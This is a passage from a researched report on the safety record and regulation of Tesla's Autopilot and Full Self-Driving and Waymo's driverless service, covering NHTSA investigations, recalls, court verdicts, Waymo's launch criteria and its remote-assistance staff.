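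In March 2019 a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the 50-year-old driver. The crash was almost the same as Brown's nearly three years earlier, which also happened on a road that Autopilot was not designed for. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions among the contributing causes.

### How NHTSA came to find a defect

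The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can order a recall, and for years the two agencies disagreed. NHTSA closed its own inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to investigate whether foreseeable misuse made Autopilot unsafe. NHTSA (2020) replied that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted.

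NHTSA also rejected the idea of checking that every Level 2 system stayed within its design conditions, which include weather, light, traffic and speed as well as road type. The systems differed widely and changed with each software update, so NHTSA doubted that any single test could cover them all, and it said that an attentive driver was supposed to manage such conditions anyway. A general test would have been hard to write, but that was a weak reason for leaving Autopilot alone, since the agency needed only to compare Tesla's list of suitable roads with the roads where the system would turn on.

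In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation after several Teslas had crashed into emergency vehicles or at other roadside scenes marked by flashing lights or cones. In June 2022 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA22002, the last stage before deciding on a recall. By then it had noticed that in many of the crashes, drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still did not react. Krisher reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

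In its investigation EA22002, NHTSA studied crash data, tested cars, consulted specialists in human behaviour and requested information from Tesla and its competitors. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. Staff examined video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for 446 crashes that happened up to August 2022. They reviewed the other 510, which happened up to August 2023, mainly using the reports Tesla submitted under the federal crash-reporting order.

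| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left its lane on a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on |
| Set aside | 489 | Too little data, another driver's fault, Autopilot not in use, or otherwise outside the inquiry |

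All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to the problem, which killed 14 people, were in the first group. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes (at least ten seconds in 19 of them), for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in eight.

Among 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered within that last second. In July 2023, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path, seven years after Brown died in a similar collision. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the 2023 crash.

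These numbers cover only crashes, so they leave out every case in which an attentive driver took over and prevented one. They show that inattention was behind many Autopilot crashes, but not how common it was among Autopilot users or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA could not work out a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla did not know about every crash. Its cars mostly reported crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag.

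NHTSA also compared Tesla's design with those of other carmakers and called the company an "industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design in effect discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving and required little of those who did nothing. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". NHTSA wrote that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

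But Tesla's competitors have had similar crashes. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026) found that overreliance had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Tesla's use of steering torque to check attention cannot explain those deaths, because a hands-free system cannot depend on that check.

### The recall and the doubts about it

On December 12, 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles, every model it had built in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The recall, a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, was a software update. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also said in the filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after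 doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) set out.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting in which steering by hand switches off the cruise control too |
| Drivers used Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls |
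| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they turned it on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera was available |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes prevented drivers from turning Autopilot on outside its intended roads, a restriction the NTSB had asked for more than six years earlier. The suspension was the strongest measure because it penalized drivers for ignoring the warnings.

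On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. Part of the update was a setting that owners had to turn on themselves and could turn off, even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates for related problems, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall. NHTSA asked why in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

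Twenty crashes in a fleet of two million cars do not show that the remedy failed, because any safety measure leaves some crashes. Judging the remedy requires knowing how many miles drivers covered on Autopilot before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures in May 2024. By late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the update. Tesla can evidently change its whole fleet in a way that Uber's competitors or an ordinary carmaker could not, but establishing whether a change has made drivers more attentive takes much longer. NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving and upgraded that investigation in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software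 Updates* (2026).

### The name

Hart had objected to the name "Autopilot" in 2017. He wrote that airline pilots know they still have plenty to do when the autopilot is on, but the public may conclude that they can ignore the road. NHTSA made the same criticism in 2024, noting that other carmakers preferred words such as "assist" or "team". Both judged how people understand the word, but neither measured its effect on drivers. Brown had owned his car for months and received seven warnings on his last trip, so his own experience of Autopilot may have influenced him more than its name.

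In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of false advertising, saying that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the second name. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had broken state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to build and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to correct its marketing first. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, after selling the feature under that name for more than ten years, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences.

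### Warned and responsible

Tesla's defence has changed little since 2016. After the Williston report, Tesla said it would be "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving and that they had to stay attentive. After Mountain View, it emphasised that Huang had received several warnings, as Digital Trends' *Tesla says driver ignored warnings from Autopilot in fatal California crash* reported. Tesla also pointed to more frequent alerts for inattentive drivers and to its own research, which it said showed people drive more safely with Autopilot than without it.

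Part of Tesla's defence is clearly right. The manual was explicit, and Brown and Huang both ignored it. NHTSA said in 2022 that every state's laws hold the human driver responsible. But Huang's warnings were about his hands, not about the barrier the car was heading for. The defence is weakest where drivers did what the car required. NHTSA found that drivers were crashing even though they had met Tesla's criteria for attention, so an inattentive person could pass the company's test. The agency also took the view that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect in the system, which matters because Tesla could foresee the misuse.

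A jury considered the same question in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

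On August 1, 2025, the federal jury in Miami assigned McGee 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Unlike Brown and Huang, the victims had never agreed to supervise the car and would not have seen a warning in its manual. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it.

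## Tesla Full Self-Driving and the widening of a public beta

Tesla's Autopilot manual listed the roads the system was for, but Full Self-Driving (FSD) came with no such list. Tesla designed FSD to steer, turn and stop on city streets, among traffic lights, cyclists and pedestrians, though it was still a Level 2 system that the customer had to supervise. Between 2020 and 2026, Tesla expanded FSD from a small invited group to more than 1.7 million subscribers, and federal regulators usually lagged behind.

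### Who could use it, and on what evidence

Tesla sent FSD over the air to the first customers on October 20, 2020. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) calls this group a limited early access population. Musk promised a slow and cautious rollout, and the release notes warned that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst moment. This release removed the most important limit, because a Tesla could now drive itself where people walk and cross the street. Tesla justified it by pointing to its care in choosing the testers and offered no test results.

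In September 2021 Tesla began admitting owners to the beta based on their driving rather than by invitation. Owners who had paid for FSD could press a button to request the beta, and Tesla then gave them a Safety Score out of 100. The score was based on hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, collision warnings and how often Autopilot had shut off because the driver ignored its alerts. Tesla admitted owners with perfect scores first and later accepted lower scores.

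This was probably the most careful screening Tesla ever did of its customers, but it did not measure how good the software was. It was also an odd way to choose people to supervise the software, because four of the five measures were about how a person drives. Someone who brakes gently and keeps their distance may still be bad at monitoring a car that drives itself. Only the fifth measure, Autopilot shut-offs, was directly about that skill.

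On November 24, 2022, Musk announced in a short post, without safety figures, that anyone in North America who had bought the option could have the beta, whatever their score. In spring 2024 Tesla gave US owners a free month of the software. It also renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after California accused it of false advertising (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). The new name described the driver's job more accurately, but without "Beta" it no longer indicated that the software was unfinished.

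Tesla does not routinely publish how many cars have FSD, but the federal actions against it give a rough series.

| Date | Federal action | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Recall over rolling stops | 53,822 |
| February 2023 | Recall over behaviour at junctions and speed limits | 362,758 |
| October 2024 | Investigation of crashes in poor visibility | 2,410,002 |
| October 2025 | Investigation of traffic violations | 2,882,566 |
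| March 2026 | Poor-visibility investigation upgraded | 3,203,754 |

The last three are NHTSA's estimates of cars equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may rarely use it. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that active subscriptions worldwide reached 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. More than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. By then, FSD was available in nine EU countries and had over 100,000 users there. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe because Germany had called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States.

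Version 15 began reaching a first wave of customers on November 21, 2026. Tesla said it had improved the rate of critical interventions, when a person has to step in to prevent something dangerous, by a factor of 25. Nedelea pointed out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not disclose the starting rate or the conditions. In *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, Faisal (2026) cites an outside estimate that the new rate would be about one critical intervention per 50,000 miles.

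If that estimate is right, the software is far better than the version Tesla sent to its first testers. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need to step in about once every four years, and would have to be watching at that moment.

### Two recalls

The October 2020 version included a feature that Tesla called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop (a junction where every road has a stop sign) at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to the recall report, the owner had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be below 5.6 mph already. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility had to be sufficient, and no road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 mph.

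The law requires drivers to come to a full stop at stop signs, though plenty of them roll through. Tesla knew of no crash that the feature had caused, and Musk said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and January 19, 2022, and decided the next day to disable the feature, 15 months after releasing it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, which is a generous description because Tesla made the decision after those two meetings. More testing by customers would not have exposed rolling stops as a fault, because the software was doing what Tesla intended.

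The second recall came soon after Tesla opened the beta to all buyers. On January 25, 2023, two months after Musk's announcement, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about four kinds of behaviour and asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists them:

- crossing some junctions on a yellow light that had been showing for a while
- not stopping for long enough at some stop signs
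- responding badly to changes in the speed limit
- going straight on from some turn-only lanes

Tesla agreed to the recall on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" and said the behaviour occurred only in rare circumstances. Fortune (2023) called the recall the most serious action against the company up to then.

NHTSA said it had found the four faults in tests during its own investigation, according to Michigan Public (2023). Tesla searched its records and found 18 warranty claims since May 2019 that might be related. Warranty claims are a poor guide to everything Tesla knew, since its cars also send it data. But the way the faults were found matters for the argument that public use exposes what tests miss, because the regulator's test drivers raised these problems even though several hundred thousand cars had the software.

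### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers every Tesla with the system, about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, none of them fatal, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Drivers also complained that the car had turned into oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

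Eleven reports involved cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. Tesla had promised in the 2023 recall to improve its cars' behavior in turn-only lanes. NHTSA's summary does not date the individual incidents, so a few may have happened before the update, but the recall evidently did not fix the problem.

Tesla's position has always been that an attentive driver can correct the car's mistakes. This investigation partly tests that claim, because NHTSA wanted to know whether some of FSD's manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come without warning. At least some of the cars that ran a red light had first stopped completely. A driver in a stopped car would reasonably assume that it is waiting for green, and may have a second or less to react when it pulls away. Some cars also changed lanes into oncoming traffic with little warning.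 The inattention behind many Autopilot crashes would not explain cases like these, because even a careful driver could fail to react in time.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. This counts in Tesla's favour as learning from public use, but it concerned only one junction, and it took complaints, crash reports and the Maryland authorities to establish the pattern.

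Tesla also released an FSD update in the week the investigation opened, Carrier Management (2025) reported. By December 3, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked how many miles customers had driven with FSD on. The 62 complaints are hard to interpret without that figure. Tesla received several deadline extensions, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

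### When the cameras cannot see

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and Electrek writes that Tesla's engineers had advised against this. To compensate, Tesla added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 18, 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected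 it.

The crash that killed a pedestrian happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes of this kind, and NHTSA thinks that some may have gone unreported as a result. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths from federal filings, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those filings.

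In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have made the change because drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. But it also made the warning easier to miss, and the investigation is about drivers who were not warned in time. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

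The letter then quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about the system's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. Tesla's answers were due on August 12.

### Tesla's case for a large fleet

Tesla's best argument for releasing FSD so widely is that a large fleet encounters more rare situations than any one driver. In October 2024 it wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its global fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. It concluded that FSD could react safely to any strange situation, however rare. On the October 2026 earnings call, a Tesla executive said that the first 90% of the problem is relatively easy and that the difficulty lies in the long tail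 of unusual cases (郭, 2026, *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*).

The arithmetic behind this is sound. If a dangerous situation arises once in ten million miles, a test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet it about once every 100 days. A million customers, each driving 30 miles a day, would meet it about three times a day. A company with only the test fleet might not see the situation at all before launch, and it would not see enough examples to train on.

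Tesla's use of the argument has two problems. First, half a million miles every 3.5 minutes is about 200 million miles a day, which must include the miles people drive themselves. Cameras can record a strange situation just as well when a person is driving, so much of this benefit does not depend on customers testing FSD. The beta adds valuable knowledge of how the software behaves when it is in control, but that knowledge builds up over far fewer miles.

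The second problem is that drivers can meet a situation many times without the company noticing that something went wrong. Tesla's customers must have met sun glare, fog and dust constantly after the change to cameras in 2021, yet work on the update that NHTSA is now examining began three years later, the day after Tesla reported a death. Tesla also told NHTSA that it cannot reliably pick out the relevant crashes from its own data, so it will learn less from its fleet than the mileage suggests. The improvement in the software suggests that Tesla may well have learned a great deal from FSD's customers that it has never published, but the public record shows only that exposure on this scale did not bring common failures to light quickly.

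Tesla also has commercial reasons to want FSD in as many cars as possible. Musk has said that autonomy will determine whether the company is worth a lot of money or "basically zero", according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*.

### Fewer demands on the driver

FSD initially used Autopilot's check for torque on the steering wheel. In 2021 Tesla also began using the cabin camera to judge whether the driver was paying attention, and in mid-2024 it made the camera the main check under FSD. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road no longer had to nudge the wheel to silence a reminder.

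By itself, this change was an improvement because it addressed the NTSB's objection to relying on steering-wheel torque. But how strictly the camera monitors drivers depends on settings that Tesla can change overnight in every car. In August 2025 Musk wrote that a coming update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention".

On December 4, 2025, an FSD user who had been on the phone for an extended period asked on X whether version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Perhaps he meant only that the software would allow it. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, and Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters, forbids drivers to read, write or send messages in a moving car. These laws still apply to someone using FSD, because at Level 2 the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. A customer who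 took Musk at his word could be fined, and would be looking at a phone if they had to take over from FSD.

The July letter describes a promotional video that Tesla posted, in which drivers dance, handle a coffee maker and slide the seat back until the wheel is out of reach. Musk shared another, in which a man makes an espresso, sits with his legs crossed away from the pedals and says he could even take a nap. Nearly six years after the first release, NHTSA still had to ask Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is driving, and to say where drivers may put their hands and which forms of misuse it had planned for.

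Tesla screened drivers in 2021, but by 2026 it was also promoting FSD to older people, some of whom might have trouble supervising it. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old who uses FSD to visit her family. Osmonbekov quoted injury lawyers, who have an interest in the matter, objecting that people with slow reactions or failing eyesight are the least able to supervise the software. Their objection follows from Tesla's own instruction that nothing in FSD replaces an attentive driver, although an older person who would otherwise drive unaided might still be safer with it.

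### Austin without a driver

In June 2025 Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. It used a small number of Model Y cars in a limited part of the city, carried only invited passengers at first, and put an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor each trip. In early 2026 Tesla began to run some of the cars without a monitor. By February 2026 the fleet had been in 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, according to Osmonbekov. A monitor was presumably aboard for most of that distance.

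Tesla's launch in Austin suggests a limit to its argument for a large fleet. Customers had been supervising FSD on city streets for more than four and a half years, in numbers no competitor could match. When Tesla itself had to take responsibility for the driving, it still started with a few cars, a geofence and paid staff, much as its competitors had. The supervised miles may have made the service possible sooner, but they did not let Tesla skip the cautious stage.

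By the end of September 2026 the service had covered nearly two million miles without a driver, after roughly an eightfold rise in one quarter. On September 3 Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors.

NHTSA opened a query the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency says it will examine the technical data behind Tesla's own certification of the car and, in particular, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some federal safety standards do not apply to a car without these controls. It sent the company 21 requests. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA gave it 30 days, until October 30.

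On October 9 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Y and Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. The evidence so far is thin and consists mostly of social media videos. Six weeks after the evaluation began, Tesla listed more appropriate speeds in school zones among the improvements in version 15 of FSD.

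Tesla expects to let some customers use FSD without supervision around the middle of 2027. Musk said in October that outside buyers might be able to purchase a Cybercab by the end of 2026. Cybercab owners could not take over from the software even if they were watching the road.

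## Waymo's expansion by area, conditions and permit

In autumn 2012, three years before Tesla released Autopilot, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who commuted by freeway. The volunteers drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they might need to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that cameras would record them. Engineers now call this kind of system Level 2, and the project later became Waymo.

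### What the cameras showed

The volunteers liked the cars. One told Google that she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers did not watch the road as they had promised. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a man who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told an audience in Frankfurt that others had texted or put on makeup. Google stopped the trial after a few weeks, when one volunteer fell asleep.

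Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but the evidence on how long people take to resume driving was discouraging. Its 2015 account cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. A driver who has just taken over may also not know what is happening around the car. Krafcik dated the change of plan to 2013, when the company committed to cars that need no human driver. Google also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

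Both accounts come from a company that had staked its business on driverless cars, and neither gives the number of volunteers who lapsed. The size of the trial is also uncertain, since Jalopnik refers to a handful of employees, while Chris Urmson, who ran the project, spoke of 140 testing the cars (Fortune, 2016). Still, the volunteers behaved this way knowing that Google was filming them and could take the car back.

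The trial is a good example of learning from weak automation. Google reviewed its recordings, which Uber rarely did, and changed its whole product because of them. This took only a few weeks and involved only employees. The lesson was not widely adopted, though. Google published its account in October 2015, the same month that Tesla released Autopilot to its customers.

### One area at a time

Waymo's driverless cars had nobody inside to correct mistakes, so the company limited the risk mainly by restricting where they could go. It starts in a new region with a small fleet that is closed to the public and that human specialists drive at first (Waymo, 2023). As it prepared to open in downtown Phoenix, it planned to offer rides first to employees, with a vehicle operator at the wheel, and then to members of the public it had approved as testers (Waymo, 2022).

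Waymo's first area was the suburbs east of Phoenix, where it began carrying invited riders in 2017. In its application for a driverless permit, Waymo reported 5 million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. By then it had removed test drivers from some cars in the Phoenix area. These cars stayed inside a defined zone where Waymo had already tested extensively, while a separate fleet kept its test drivers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020.

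San Francisco took about as long. Waymo started with simulation and closed-course tests, then drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles there in 2021 with specialists at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). In January 2023 it passed its first million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle (Waymo, *First Million Rider-Only Miles*). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. EVMagz lists Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta as the next launches, after which the pace changed.

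| Area | Earlier step | Riders from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | Invited riders from 2017 | Driverless rides for anyone, October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Testing with operators in 2021; operators removed in March 2022 | 2024 |
| Miami | Driverless operation from November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | Driverless operation announced in November 2025 | Invited riders, February 2026 |
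| San Diego, Tampa, Denver | Driverless rides for employees, announced in July 2026 | Invited riders, September 2026 |

The time between Waymo's first driverless cars in a city and its first outside passengers there shrank to two or three months. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls removing the driver "routine". In each new city, the company compares the software's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where needed. It reports finding fewer peculiarities with every city, which is plausible given how many driverless miles it has driven. Waymo still admitted riders gradually. It opened Dallas to everyone in August 2026, about six months after the first invitations, according to Waymo (2026). By September it was carrying riders in 14 cities, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026).

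Waymo's service was also limited by type of road. Before November 2026, it used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In California, which licenses driverless services, Waymo also had to seek approval for new territory and new vehicle models.

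### What Waymo checks before a launch

Waymo's standard for a launch is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase it took from industry and regulatory definitions of safety. It published a general framework in 2020, just before opening its Phoenix service. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the framework works. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), also by Waymo staff, gives the criteria for approving a particular release. Waymo applies these criteria to new areas, new vehicles and any software update that affects safety.

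| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, each against a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes a measurable test |
| Collision avoidance | How the software handles dangers that other road users create, against a reference driver |
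| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must go out and retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often cars break priority rules in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
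| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline |
| Field safety | Monitoring after launch, with the option of suspending the service |

Before driverless cars enter a new operational design domain, Waymo runs the candidate software through a set of simulated conflicts and counts the collisions and serious injuries. It compares the software's collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are already on the hazard, which is a stricter comparison than the average motorist. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the resulting report also covers how the new domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios Waymo had to add.

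Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. Waymo fixes the targets before it sees the results. A steering committee of senior staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave out a difficult condition such as denser fog, introduce the software to the fleet in phases, cap the total mileage, and assign fewer miles to a city whose weather is less familiar. Limiting mileage limits total risk, which depends on how far the cars drive as well as how well they drive.

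This is far more than Uber had in Tempe or than Tesla published for Full Self-Driving. But an outsider cannot use Waymo's criteria to check a launch, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The final judgement is also qualitative. Waymo does not add the twelve results into a score, and no single failing indicator automatically stops a release, though individual events have blocked or restricted deployments. The safety case's writers worked separately from the testers, and another internal reviewer looked for bias, but all of them answered to Waymo.

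### What the remote staff do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote assistance staff answer specific questions from the cars' software, which can accept or reject the advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way from a US centre and 250 from one abroad. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. A specialised team in the United States deals with police, other emergency workers and the aftermath of collisions.

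These staff cannot steer, so someone may have to go to a car that is stuck. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer climbed into a Waymo car, spent nearly a minute disengaging the software with the company's help, and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a study of stopped driverless vehicles, found that in many incidents emergency workers had to get remote help or disable the system by hand.

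One person can help 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but many sent a request for confirmation first. Waymo acknowledged that the requests formed a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and suggested that the queue may have been badly managed.

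Smith, a law scholar who works on automated driving, also questions whether such a car is always Level 4. He would call it Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for advice. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, as a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 may be the better label, because the car is depending on a person. The safety researcher Philip Koopman makes a related objection in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even though they do not hold a steering wheel. Waymo's description of the division of work seems accurate, but it leaves out how much can depend on one answer from an assistant.

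### The school buses

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It was the first vehicle to stop, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Other drivers went past the bus. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, none of which hit anyone.

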